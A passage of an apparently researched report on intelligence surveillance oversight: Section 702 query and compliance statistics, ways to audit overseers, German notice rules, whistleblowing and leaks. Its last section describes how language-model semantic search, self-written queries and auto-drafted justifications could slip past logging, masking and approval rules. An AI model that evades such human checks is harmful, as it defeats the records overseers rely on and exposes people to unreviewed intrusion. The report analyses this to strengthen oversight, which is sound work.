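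The FBI told PCLOB's staff that it had not formally studied the cause, but it suggested "significant operational need" and said that employees had become more familiar with the rules. Greater familiarity might lead agents to run more of these searches, or to correctly label searches they would once have missed, which would improve record-keeping without adding intrusion. Auditors could distinguish the two by having the same people relabel a random sample of searches from each year. The FBI could not supply figures for earlier years, so nobody can tell whether 2024 was unusually low.

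An increase can also be harmless. The FBI's searches solely for evidence of a crime rose from 113 to 1,081 in 2025. RISAA largely banned such searches, but all 1,081 fell under an exception for material that the government must preserve or hand over in court cases, including evidence that helps a defendant.

### Targets, orders and ranges

The 349,823 Section 702 targets that ODNI reports can be individuals, groups, organisations or foreign governments, so the figure isn't a count of people. The NSA counts someone who uses three email addresses as one target if it knows the addresses belong to the same person, and as three if it doesn't. ODNI doesn't publish the number of accounts under Section 702 surveillance. It does publish a similar figure for business-records orders, which involved 268,369 unique identifiers in 2025, so counting accounts is at least technically feasible.

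The number of court orders is an even poorer guide to the scale of surveillance. The FISC issued no Section 702 orders in 2021, although the programme had 232,432 targets that year, because the court had extended its review of the government's application and the previous approval stayed in force. Official counts can also differ, because the courts' administrators count each certification separately, while ODNI counts a ruling on several certifications as one order.

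Communications companies could check the government's totals, but US law lets them publish only a range for the number of national security demands they receive. A company that uses ranges of 500 reports 0–499 whether it received no demands or 499. If ten companies each report a range this wide, their combined total is uncertain by almost 5,000.

Officials sometimes miscount as well. In 2022 the NSA discovered errors in its figures for each of the previous five years. ODNI had reported that the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center used 9,707 US person terms to search the content of messages in 2018. The corrected figure was 13,892, which is 43 per cent higher. The NSA blamed staff training and its counting method, among other things. The Justice Department reviewed the approvals the NSA had missed and found they met the legal standard, but the public had relied on the wrong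 number for more than three years.

### Estimating incidental collection privately

None of these totals includes the number of Americans' messages that the agencies collect incidentally. Officials have argued that, to count them, analysts would have to investigate the nationality of people they would otherwise ignore. In 2022 Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer of Princeton University proposed a way round this problem in *Estimating Incidental Collection in Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. An agency knows which accounts appear in its intercepted messages, and communications companies know roughly where their users are. The method combines this information without revealing either side's list to the other. In simplified form, it works like this:

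1. The agency lists the accounts in its collection and the number of messages involving each. The companies list the accounts of their users in the United States.
2. The participants scramble the account names with secret keys. Once everyone has applied a key, the same account produces the same code on every list, but no participant can turn the code back into a name alone.
3. The agency encrypts its message counts in a way that lets a computer add them without decrypting them.
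4. The computer adds the encrypted counts for accounts that appear on both sides, and the participants decrypt only the total.

Suppose the agency holds 14 messages involving the Ohio dealer, six involving a student in Boston and 30 involving a shipping clerk in Izmir. The companies' lists include the dealer and the student, so the method counts 20 messages. No company learns that the agency has the dealer's messages. If two companies both list his phone number, the method still counts his messages only once.

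Kulshrestha and Mayer found that the method was fast enough for data on the scale of Section 702. Its main weakness is that it uses location as a proxy for nationality, so it would miss an American living in Istanbul and count a Turkish student in Boston. The companies would have to cooperate, and the agency could still leave out part of its collection. But these problems don't justify having no estimate, because even from a total that was wrong by a quarter, Congress could learn whether the programme collects thousands of Americans' messages or hundreds of millions.

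A random sample would be simpler. If a tenth of all the messages involved an American, checking 5,000 messages chosen at random would usually give an estimate between about 9.2 and 10.8 per cent. Analysts would have to intrude on the privacy of the people in those messages, but the NSA accepted a similar intrusion in 2011, when it reviewed 5,081 bundles of messages for the FISC.

### What a 99 per cent compliance rate covers

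The government says the FBI now follows the query rules almost all the time. *Section 702 by the Numbers* puts the compliance rate at 98.9 per cent, while PCLOB's staff give 98.66 per cent for the year from April 2024. The staff's figure rises to 99.3 per cent if they count only failures to meet the legal standard for a search, and not mistakes such as a missing approval. All these rates cover only queries that the FBI itself identified as US person queries.

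To see how much this matters, suppose an agency records 10,000 queries and auditors find 150 violations among them. The compliance rate is 98.5 per cent. Now suppose that staff also ran 2,000 queries that the system didn't record, and that 600 of these broke the rules. The true rate is:

1 − (150 + 600) / (10,000 + 2,000) = 93.75 per cent

If auditors know that 2,000 queries are missing but can't examine them, they can still calculate the lowest and highest possible compliance rates. The rate would be about 82 per cent if all the missing queries broke the rules and 98.75 per cent if none did. Publishing that range would be more honest than publishing 98.5 per cent. The FBI can't calculate even a range for its filter tool because it doesn't know how many searches agents made with it.

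Comparisons with earlier years are difficult too. Before RISAA, the Justice Department checked samples from about 20 to 30 field offices, and one person's errors could change the result. From December 2023 to May 2024, 5.29 per cent of the queries it reviewed broke the rules. Excluding one analyst who had misunderstood the procedures, the figure would have been 1.61 per cent.

The NSA's compliance rate for choosing targets, at least 99.82 per cent since mid-2021, is also easy to misread. The government divides the number of errors in six months by the average number of accounts under surveillance, many of which the NSA may have chosen years earlier. With 300,000 accounts, a rate of 99.82 per cent would mean 540 errors, or about one for every 556 accounts. If analysts had chosen only 30,000 of those accounts in that period and made all the errors on them, they would have made about one error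 for every 56 decisions, which would still be a fairly good record.

### Measuring the overseers

A low number of reported violations can reflect either good conduct or poor detection, and telling which requires measuring how well the overseers find violations.

The most direct way to measure how many violations auditors miss is to plant errors. A senior inspector could add 50 improper queries about invented people to the records awaiting audit, without telling the auditors. If they catch 40, their detection rate is about 80 per cent. If they also find 150 real violations, the best estimate of the true number is 150 / 0.8, or about 188. With only 50 test errors, the true number could reasonably be anywhere from about 170 to 225.

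Tests like this can reveal unexpected failures. In 2015 the press reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had got banned items past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Planted queries would need careful labels in a separate file so that nobody later mistook them for real intelligence. They would test only for the types of violation the inspector had thought of, and only in systems the auditors already check.

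Comparing two independent searches can help estimate how many violations were missed, including kinds that nobody thought to plant. Suppose an agency's staff find 60 violations in a set of records and outside inspectors, working separately, find 40, of which 24 are on both lists. The staff caught 24 of the inspectors' 40, or 60 per cent. If they caught the same share of all violations, there were about 100 in total (60 / 0.6). The two teams found 76 different violations between them, so about 24 remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to find the same obvious violations, and it doesn't cover systems that neither team examined.

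The other candidates are cheaper because they rely on information that overseers mostly have already.

| Measure | What it could show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to discovery | Whether violations last for days or years | Long-running violations are missing until someone finds them |
| Share found independently | How much the overseer depends on self-reporting | The share also rises if the agency stops reporting |
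| Recommendations carried out | Whether the agency responds to criticism | An overseer can improve the score by asking for easy changes |
| Planted errors caught | How well auditors detect known types of violation | Real violations may be harder to recognise |
| Repeat violations | Whether earlier remedies worked | Officials can describe a repeat as a new problem |

Average time to discovery can make oversight seem to have improved recently even when it has not, because the average leaves out faults that overseers have not yet found. If ten faults begin every year, and overseers find five of them after one year and five after six, the true average is three and a half years. But an average calculated two years after the faults began would include only the five found quickly, and would come to one year. Similarly, any average calculated before the phone-records and upstream violations were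 discovered would have left out their long delays. It is safer to wait and compare the share of faults that overseers found within a fixed time, such as two years, although this too leaves out faults that nobody has ever found.

The Government Accountability Office already reports the share of its recommendations that agencies have carried out after four years. An intelligence overseer could do the same but list the important recommendations separately. Otherwise an agency that followed nine recommendations to update training manuals and refused one to fix its query log would score 90 per cent. Repeat violations are harder for an agency to explain away. Three findings in seven years that CSIS had breached its duty of candour are much stronger evidence of a failed remedy than any single ruling.

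GUARDINT, a research project on intelligence oversight in Britain, France and Germany, set out to develop an oversight index. Its researchers also surveyed journalists and campaign groups that scrutinise the agencies, which is useful because official statistics don't cover the obstacles these people face. But an index of legal powers, resources and outsiders' experience mainly measures the capacity for oversight, and an inspector may have every listed power but seldom use any of them.

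The ranking also depends on how the parts of the index are weighted. Suppose one country scores 9 out of 10 for legal powers and 3 for public reporting, while another scores 5 and 8. With equal weights, the second country ranks higher, averaging 6.5 to the first's 6. If legal powers count double, the first ranks higher, averaging 7 to the second's 6. Publishing the separate scores would be more informative than publishing a single rank, and would let readers who care mostly about public reporting weight the scores accordingly.

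The US government must already report every violation it identifies to the FISC, so ODNI could start by using those reports to publish a yearly table of when each type of violation began, when someone discovered it and whether that person worked for the agency. These details would seldom reveal a target or a technical method. Where they might, ODNI could group several cases together or delay an entry, as long as it published how many entries it was holding back.

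## Notice to targets, whistleblowers and leaks

The machine-tool dealer in Ohio can't complain about an agent reading his mail until he learns that it happened. Better statistics could show the public how often agencies break the rules, but he still wouldn't know that he had been a target. Some countries require officials to notify people once surveillance ends. Elsewhere, he would probably find out only through a prosecution, a lawsuit or an insider who decides to talk.

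### How notice works in Germany

Germany's G 10 act, named after the article of the constitution that protects private communications, requires notice to targets. A parliamentary panel appoints the members of the G 10 Commission, which approves surveillance in advance and supervises what targets are told afterwards.

Suppose the domestic intelligence service taps the phone of an engineer in Stuttgart because it suspects him of spying. The rule then works as follows:

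1. When the tap ends, the service must in principle tell him about it.
2. The service may wait for as long as it can't rule out a danger to the purpose of the surveillance, or foresees wider harm to the country.
3. If twelve months pass without notice, the service needs the commission's consent to wait any longer, and the commission sets the length of the delay.
4. After five years the commission may decide that he will never be told. It must find unanimously that a reason for secrecy still exists and almost certainly always will.

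A target can't challenge the tap in court until he receives notice, though he can complain to the commission if he suspects he is being tapped. Bavaria's own intelligence law, the *BayVSG*, also allows notice to be withheld permanently after five years, provided the service deletes the data and can no longer use them against the target.

The panel publishes the results. The table gives the decisions for 2022 from the Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium's *Bericht über die Durchführung des Gesetzes* (2024). The table's second column covers demands for customer data from companies such as airlines and banks, and the use of devices that identify or locate mobile phones.

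| Decision in 2022 | Individual interception | Customer data and phone tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | 187 (16%) | 88 (20%) |
| Defer | 761 (66%) | 305 (68%) |
| Never notify | 67 (6%) | 30 (7%) |
| Notice impossible, for example because the person had died | 143 (12%) | 25 (6%) |
| Total | 1,158 | 448 |

The 16 per cent figure understates how many people are eventually notified, because many of the deferred cases may still end in notice. Among the interception cases that reached a final decision and where notice was possible, about three in four people were to be told (187 of 254). That share is rough, because the commission must wait five years before it can rule out notice permanently, so the people to be told and the people never to be told come from different periods.

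A long operation can also delay notice without anyone deciding to defer it. The duty to notify targets starts only when the surveillance ends, and the authorities can renew an order every three months as long as the legal conditions hold. The number of main targets rose from 716 in the second half of 2019 to 8,322 in the second half of 2022, mostly because of one operation against Islamist terrorism that had been running since 2018.

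Few people seem to act on what they learn. In 2022 the commission received nine complaints, and only three lawsuits over earlier surveillance were pending, one of which the court dismissed. Some people may be satisfied with an explanation, but lawsuits are also hard to win. The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, 2025) held that the burden of proof in a damages claim does not shift to the state if the commission reviewed and approved the surveillance.

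In *Informationsumfang im Berichtswesen zu Eingriffen der Nachrichtendienste in die Grundrechte* (2026), a reply to questions from the Left party, the German government argued that the act postpones court review without abolishing it, and that the commission provides equivalent protection in the meantime. This fairly describes most deferred cases, but for the 67 people who will never be told, the commission is a permanent substitute for a court.

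Notice works least well for bulk surveillance. When the foreign intelligence service searched international traffic with selected terms in 2022, only 16 people were considered for notice, and four of them were to be told. A claimant who had challenged such searches could cite only the published totals for 2012. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht, the highest administrative court, reasoned in *BVerwG 6 A 9.14, Judgment of 14 Dezember 2016* (2016) that the commission's supervision makes up for the obstacles facing individual claimants. The Istanbul broker would not get a letter, because the Constitutional Court accepted in 2020 that the state need not notify foreigners abroad.

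This system is about to change. In October 2024 the Constitutional Court found part of the law on bulk surveillance unconstitutional and gave legislators until the end of 2026 to repair it (Mihr, Jung and Härting, 2026, *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts*). On 13 November 2026 parliament passed a much broader reform. It transfers oversight to the Independent Control Council, according to *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht* (Hausding, 2026). In *Maßlos, unkontrolliert und intransparent* (2026), Kelber, a former federal data protection commissioner, objected that the July draft weakened the rights of people under surveillance. He also pointed out that the council's first public report on its new work would cover 2028 to 2030, and so could not appear before 2031. If the final law keeps that timetable, the public could go years without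 figures like those in the table.

### When a tribunal can replace notice

Five German lawyers challenged the G 10 act before the European Court of Human Rights in *Klass v. Germany* (1978). None could prove that his phone had been tapped, but the court heard the case because secrecy would otherwise shield the surveillance from review. The lawyers lost on the merits. The court accepted that notifying targets can reveal an agency's methods and sources long after an operation ends, so a state may withhold notice while that danger lasts.

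Later judgments let governments choose between notifying targets and hearing complaints from people who had no proof of surveillance. In *Kennedy v. United Kingdom* (2010) the court upheld a British system with no duty of notice, because anyone who suspected interception could apply to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. Russia offered neither. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) the court observed that people there were unlikely to learn of interception unless prosecutors used it against them or somebody leaked it, and that the remedies depended on having proof of the interception.

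*Big Brother Watch* (2021) went further and suggested that an open tribunal might protect people better than notice does when a state intercepts in bulk, because most of those affected live abroad and an exception for national security can leave a duty of notice with hardly any effect. The court required such a body to be independent of the executive, though it need not be a court itself. It must give complainants a fair procedure, with argument from both sides as far as possible, and give reasons for its decisions. It must also be able to order an agency to stop unlawful interception and destroy the material.

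A tribunal helps people who already suspect surveillance and have the energy to pursue a complaint, such as campaign groups, while a notice can also reach people who suspected nothing. In 2015 the British Tribunal told Amnesty International that GCHQ had kept some of its communications for longer than the rules allowed, after first naming an Egyptian organisation by mistake. When the Tribunal finds nothing unlawful, it tells the complainant only that it has made no determination in his favour, which could mean that nobody intercepted his messages or that somebody did so lawfully. An independent body could help some people who have never complained by checking a random sample of surveillance cases and starting proceedings for them.

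### Notice in American criminal cases

The United States has no general duty to tell people about foreign intelligence surveillance after it ends. Prosecutors must notify a defendant if they intend to use evidence obtained through or derived from FISA surveillance, including Section 702. If the FBI reads an American's messages but does not charge him, he will therefore usually not be told.

For five years, even defendants received no notice of Section 702 surveillance. The Justice Department interpreted evidence "derived" from surveillance so narrowly that prosecutors did not disclose when the programme had led them to other evidence. Solicitor General Donald Verrilli had assured the Supreme Court in 2012 that defendants would get notice. He later learned that the department's practice was different and pressed for a change. Jamshid Muhtorov, a defendant in Colorado, received the first notice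 in October 2013. Agron Hasbajrami received a late notice in 2014, which made possible the rulings on whether queries need a warrant.

Notice can still fail when investigators find a second route to the same evidence and prosecutors rely only on that. Whether defendants receive notice also depends on what officials think the law covers. Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver convicted of sending money to the Somali group al-Shabaab, learned that the bulk phone records had played a part in his case only because officials cited the case publicly in 2013 to defend the programme. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that the collection had been illegal, but upheld his conviction because the records had not tainted the trial evidence. It also held that prosecutors must notify defendants when they use evidence derived from foreign intelligence surveillance, even if the surveillance was conducted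 under an authority other than FISA.

### Standing to sue

Someone who isn't being prosecuted can try to sue, but federal courts hear a case only if the person suing has standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 on the day it became law. They spoke regularly with people abroad whom the government was likely to target, and some had begun travelling to meet contacts in person because they no longer trusted the phone.

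The Supreme Court rejected the case by five votes to four. The majority required an injury that was "certainly impending" and thought the plaintiffs' fear depended on a chain of guesses. The government would have to target one of their contacts, use Section 702 rather than another power, win the FISC's approval and succeed in collecting the contact's communications, including some with the plaintiffs. The majority treated the travel costs as self-inflicted.

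Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought interception very likely, and some simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose each of the five steps has an 80 per cent chance. The chance for one contact is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. For a lawyer with ten such contacts, the chance that the government collects at least one of the conversations is:

1 − (1 − 0.33)^10 ≈ 0.98

This is too high, because the steps are not independent (one ruling by the FISC covers every contact). But a chain of events that looks speculative for one conversation can be close to certain to happen at least once for somebody who has many.

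The majority also reasoned that its ruling would not shield the programme from review, because defendants would get notice. At the time, no defendant had received any. A few months later, Snowden leaked an order requiring a Verizon company to hand over all its call records. With that order as evidence, the ACLU, a customer of the company, persuaded the Second Circuit to let its challenge to the phone-records programme proceed. Even plausible evidence doesn't guarantee a ruling, though. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, persuaded an appeals court in 2017 that it had plausibly alleged interception, but lost in 2021 because the government successfully claimed that defending the case would reveal state secrets.

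The United States has something like Europe's open tribunal, but not for Americans. An executive order of October 2022 let people in approved countries, including EU members and Britain, complain through their own authorities and appeal to a special Data Protection Review Court without proving that anyone had watched them. A student in Berlin could use this process, but the dealer in Ohio could not. Neither could the broker, because Turkey was not on the list of approved countries.

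### Who found it, and who made it public?

The table lists separately who first told someone outside the operation about a problem and how the public learned of it. People often confuse the two when they argue about leaks.

| Case | First source | How it became public | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrantless wiretapping after 2001 | Officials who doubted its legality | New York Times, December 2005 | The FISC took over approval in 2007; Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 |
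| AT&T's secret room | Mark Klein, a technician | A lawsuit and the press, 2006 | Congress gave the companies immunity |
| FBI letters demanding records | The Justice Department's inspector general | His published report, March 2007 | New internal controls |
| Bulk phone records | Edward Snowden | The Guardian, June 2013 | Congress ended the programme in 2015 |
| British interception of lawyers' communications | A claimant, Abdel Hakim Belhaj | Disclosure in the Tribunal, 2014 | The government conceded illegality |
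| Danish military intelligence | One or more insiders | The oversight board's announcement, August 2020 | Suspensions; an inquiry that cleared the service |
| Filters on Section 702 data | Government lawyers, then the FISC | New York Times, April 2026, for the latest ruling | An order to redesign the tools |

Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, had worked in San Francisco with equipment that copied internet traffic into a room that, he concluded, the NSA controlled. After he retired, he took AT&T's technical documents, rather than leaked intelligence files, to the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The documents supported lawsuits that never produced a final ruling on whether the surveillance was lawful, partly because the 2008 act that created Section 702 also protected the companies from liability.

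In Denmark the insiders went to the oversight board rather than a newspaper, and gave it material it had not found through its own access to the service's systems. In May 2021 the broadcaster DR reported that the NSA had used its cooperation with Denmark to spy on politicians in neighbouring countries, including Angela Merkel. Prosecutors later charged the service's suspended chief, Lars Findsen, and a former defence minister with revealing secrets. They dropped both cases in November 2023, after the intelligence services decided it was not safe to put the secret evidence before a court.

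Belhaj, a Libyan opponent of Muammar Gaddafi, was suing Britain over its alleged role in his abduction. He complained to the Tribunal that the agencies might be reading his lawyers' communications, and the case forced the government to release its internal policies on such material. In February 2015 the government conceded that the policies had been unlawful since 2010. Under the American rule, his complaint might have been dismissed for lack of standing.

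Inspection can uncover possible violations that an agency has not reported, as the inspector general's review of national security letters showed. These letters let the FBI demand records without a judge's approval. The FBI had identified 26 possible violations in its use of them over three years. When the inspector general's staff read 77 investigative files, they found that 17 contained possible violations the FBI had not reported.

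The latest ruling on the filters became public less dramatically than Snowden's files did. According to the American Prospect, the New York Times had obtained unclassified talking points that the administration had sent to members of Congress. Journalists can therefore reveal a secret ruling without publishing a classified document.

### Are leaks the main route?

Leaks have probably been the most important way for the public to learn about the largest programmes, but they aren't necessarily the main way violations are discovered. Overseers learned of the long-running NSA, CSIS and MI5 violations from the agencies or in court hearings, not from leaks. However, the US government published its 2009 and 2011 failures only after Snowden's leaks had made secrecy much harder to defend.

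Counting famous cases exaggerates the role of leaks, because it leaves out violations that overseers find and fix in secret. Suppose agencies and overseers discover 100 violations in ten years and publish five, while leaks reveal another five. Leaks then account for half of the ten violations the public knows about, but less than 5 per cent of the 105 discovered in total. Nobody outside the agencies can supply the real figures.

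A count of violations also misses the problems that leaks are best at exposing, which lie in the authorisation itself. Judges had repeatedly approved the bulk phone-records programme, so a compliance officer who found it running as authorised had nothing to report, but critics argued that the authorisation was wrong. Internal checks are poorly suited to finding such problems because everyone cleared to know about the programme has already accepted the legal argument for it.

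### Internal channels

An American intelligence employee can lawfully report a serious problem by taking an "urgent concern" to an inspector general. Under a 1998 law and later amendments, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible and send it to the head of the agency (for the intelligence community's own inspector general, the Director of National Intelligence). The head then has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't find the complaint credible, the employee may go to the committees directly, but must first tell the agency head, through the inspector general, and follow directions on how to contact the committees securely.

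A case from 2025 shows the weakness of this arrangement. In May, an intelligence official complained about Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the complaint had still not reached Congress and was so secret that officials kept it in a safe. The official's lawyer accused Gabbard's office of stalling on the security directions. Gabbard said nobody had told her until December that she needed to issue any. Leading members of the intelligence committees read a redacted version of the complaint within days of the newspaper's report.

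The complaint reportedly accused her of restricting an intelligence report for political reasons. Her office called it baseless, and the inspector general's office had judged the allegations against her not credible. That judgment may have been right, but the law is meant to let Congress decide for itself in such cases, and the person accused controlled a step that the complainant needed to complete.

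A presidential directive of 2012 and a law of 2014 forbid agencies to punish employees, for example by withdrawing a security clearance, for reporting wrongdoing through approved channels. In January 2018 Congress extended protection against reprisals to contractors, who had included Snowden. But a complainant who suffers reprisals generally has to rely on inspectors general and can't sue in an ordinary court. Presidents can remove inspectors general, as President Trump did in April 2020 when he dismissed Michael Atkinson, who had forwarded the complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment.

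Earlier experience gave insiders little reason for confidence. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, took part in an official complaint about a wasteful surveillance project and spoke to congressional investigators. He later talked to a journalist, and prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010. The case collapsed the next year, and he pleaded guilty only to a misdemeanour. By then he had lost his career.

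Britain lets people give information to IPCO without breaking their duty of confidence. This is better in one respect, because the agency doesn't decide when IPCO hears about a concern. It would work better if IPCO had to tell the insider within a fixed time whether it had opened an inquiry. The officers who knew that MI5's account of Agent X was false could presumably have used this route, but there is no public sign that any did.

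### What disclosure costs and what it corrects

The Snowden case is the hardest to judge because he took so much. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee put the total at about 1.5 million documents and concluded that most had nothing to do with programmes affecting individual privacy. Officials said that terrorists and foreign governments had changed how they communicated. This is plausible, but most of the damage assessments are secret, and the officials who wrote them had been embarrassed by the leaks. Equally, the lack of a published example doesn't prove that nobody was harmed, since an agency would be unlikely to disclose that it had lost a source.

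The benefits of the leaks are easier to document than the harms. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records, which the privacy board had found to be of little use. European judges ruled on interception systems they might otherwise never have seen. Some effects were both beneficial and harmful. After newspapers reported that the NSA was tapping links between Google's data centres, the company speeded up its encryption of those links, which protected millions of people but also deprived the NSA of intelligence.

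It makes more sense to judge each disclosure separately. Publishing the Verizon order revealed a legal interpretation that affected almost every American, and very little about how to evade surveillance beyond avoiding phones. The case for publishing documents about operations against particular foreign networks was weaker, even though the same man took both.

American law makes no such distinction. The Espionage Act has no public-interest defence, so a jury can convict without considering what the disclosure exposed. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords held that Britain's Official Secrets Act has no such defence. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended adding one, along with an independent commissioner to investigate insiders' concerns. Parliament left the defence out of the National Security Act 2023.

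The European Court of Human Rights already does some of this balancing. Constantin Bucur, who worked for Romania's intelligence service, gave a press conference in 1996 about illegal telephone tapping after his superiors dismissed his concerns. Romania convicted him, and in *Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2013) the court held that the conviction violated his freedom of expression. It considered whether he had a workable alternative to going public, how much the information mattered and what harm its disclosure did.

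Canada's secrecy law gives a defence to an insider who reveals an offence by another official, if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the interest in secrecy. He must normally have first reported it to senior officials and then to the review agency, NSIRA, and had no response within a reasonable time. These steps protect operations that an overseer could correct quietly. But the defence would be little use to someone in Snowden's position. A court had authorised the phone-records programme, so he would struggle to identify a crime, and the overseers he would have to report to already knew about the programme.

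Opponents argue that a defence would encourage people who have seen only one file to endanger operations they don't understand, and that a trial could reveal still more. The first objection is a good reason to make defendants prove that they disclosed no more than they needed to, which would exclude most bulk leaks. Hearing some evidence in closed session would partly address the second, although the collapse of the Danish prosecutions suggests that agencies may prefer to abandon a case. The defence should cover disclosures of secret legal interpretations as well as crimes, and it should not require people to report internally first when the overseers have already approved the practice.

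## Oversight of automated analysis

Insiders can report an improper search only if they know about it. When a large language model (the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) does the searching and reading, there may be no one who knows. Most rules for collected data assume that an analyst types each search and reads the results.

### Finding the dealer without naming him

A semantic search compares meanings rather than looking for particular words, as an ordinary search engine would. Software turns each message and the analyst's question into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the method.

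Suppose the question "Who is helping the broker get missile parts?" becomes (0.8, 0.6), the Ohio dealer's message about lathes becomes (0.6, 0.8), and a birthday greeting becomes (−0.6, 0.8). The software multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results:

- Lathe message: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- Birthday greeting: 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0

The dealer's message ranks first, although he never wrote "missile" and nobody typed his name or address. The FBI's rules on US person queries apply when someone uses a term linked to an American, so this search would not need a lawyer's approval or be added to the yearly count of such queries. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* describes a model that is asked who is organising a protest and identifies someone whose messages never contain the word "protest".

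A model can also write and run its own searches. After finding the dealer, it might look up his address. That search does use an American's identifier, but the system will log it as a US person query only if its designers thought to make it do so. The designers of the FBI's contact filter did not think to do this.

### Deletion dates, masks and written reasons

Agencies must delete most information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official determines in writing that it serves an intelligence purpose. A model could draft that determination for every message. Reading 100,000 drafts at a minute each would take the official about 42 working weeks, so the official would probably approve them in bulk. Analysts may also keep more material simply because a model might find something in it later, according to Just Security.

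Automated analysis could also undermine masking, which replaces the names of U.S. persons in intelligence reports with labels such as "named U.S. person #1." A reader who wants the name must ask the agency that wrote the report, and the agency records the request. A model that reads several reports about an Ohio supplier of lathes might work out the supplier's identity without a request. It might also identify the wrong supplier, and analysts could start investigating him.

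The written reasons FBI agents give for their searches would also lose much of their value if a model wrote them. Writing a reason may make an agent think before searching, but a model can produce a fluent reason for almost any search.

These problems are worse for data collected under Executive Order 12333, which allows bulk collection without a target and involves no court. One NSA programme recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. Analysts could have listened to only a tiny share of them.

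The shortage of analysts has probably protected more people than any written rule. Goitein estimates that Section 702 brings in nearly one billion communications each year. At one minute each, reading them would occupy more than 9,000 people full time. If a small model cost ten cents per million tokens (fragments of words) and the average message had 500 tokens, it could read the whole year's collection for about $50,000.

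### What the agencies are known to use

In April 2023 the FISC approved NSA procedures that separate "processing" from querying. Processing includes any "machine-initiated action designed to identify, curate, label, or organize" the data, according to the definition quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Such actions don't need the justification that a query does. But an action no longer counts as processing if it shows information to a person, or if the software itself makes "affirmative use" of it for purposes such as intelligence analysis.

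The court also accepted an NSA system that automatically builds smaller datasets from a larger pool, which analysts must then query in the normal way. In 2024 it approved a classified CIA tool that mines data as it arrives. CIA analysts have to opt in to use it, and it returns only material related to their search terms.

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the Texas Law Review, infers that these tools "likely" resemble a semantic search engine built on a large language model. This is possible, but much of the official description is redacted, and the rest would fit older indexing software equally well. The inference is weakest for the NSA, because the court ruled less than five months after ChatGPT's release. The intelligence agencies' own summary, *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications*, mentions only labelling and indexing as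 examples of how processing organises data.

There is better evidence that the US military uses language models for classified work. According to press reports cited in the note, it used Anthropic's model Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, and in choosing targets in Iran. But no public document appears to confirm that a language model reads Section 702 data. Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution* suggests that Congress ask whether the FISC has received a full description of every AI system in the programme.

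### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026 the Pentagon asked to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's spokesman replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Officials objected to a company deciding what the armed forces could do with its product.

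The Pentagon and Anthropic may have meant different things by surveillance. *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (Scott, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the government wanted to analyse commercial data on Americans in bulk, including their locations and web browsing. Agencies can buy such data without a warrant, so the Pentagon could consider the analysis lawful while Anthropic considered it mass surveillance.

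Anthropic's limits would probably not have helped the Ohio dealer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, and Scott cites a New Yorker report suggesting that this included Section 702 data.

At the end of February the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude it from defence contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. In September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon under a different law. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

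On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, signed its own contract with the Pentagon. The contract forbids "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information and "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance. The government could argue that reading the dealer's mail violates neither ban, because it collected his messages under rules and incidentally. In *Wyden Warns of AI-Powered Surveillance and Calls for Reforms to FISA*, Wyden (2026) said he had asked several leading AI companies whether agencies could use their products to analyse bulk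 data on Americans, and that none denied it.

A supplier's contract is a poor substitute for oversight because terms differ between companies and the government can switch suppliers. The dispute drew attention to uses of AI that existing law may allow, but only Congress or the courts can set limits that apply to every model.

### When does the intrusion begin?

Some legal scholars think that software alone can't invade anyone's privacy. Matthew Tokson argues that the harm comes from exposure to another person, who can judge us and impose social sanctions. A program that indexes the dealer's mail can't do either. This view also has a practical advantage, because an agency has to run software over messages even to remove the ones it shouldn't have. If every step needed its own justification, the rules would discourage the filters that protect Americans. The FISC found that processing might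 increase privacy.

The best opposing argument is that software can harm people before anyone looks at the data. The FISC gave the example of a program that puts an American on a no-fly list without any official reading his messages. Processing can also create new information. Suppose a model labels every American in the database with a probable religion, illness and political leaning. Even if nobody has opened the results, an official could get a list of likely opponents in seconds, and people who knew about the labels might be afraid to write to relatives abroad.

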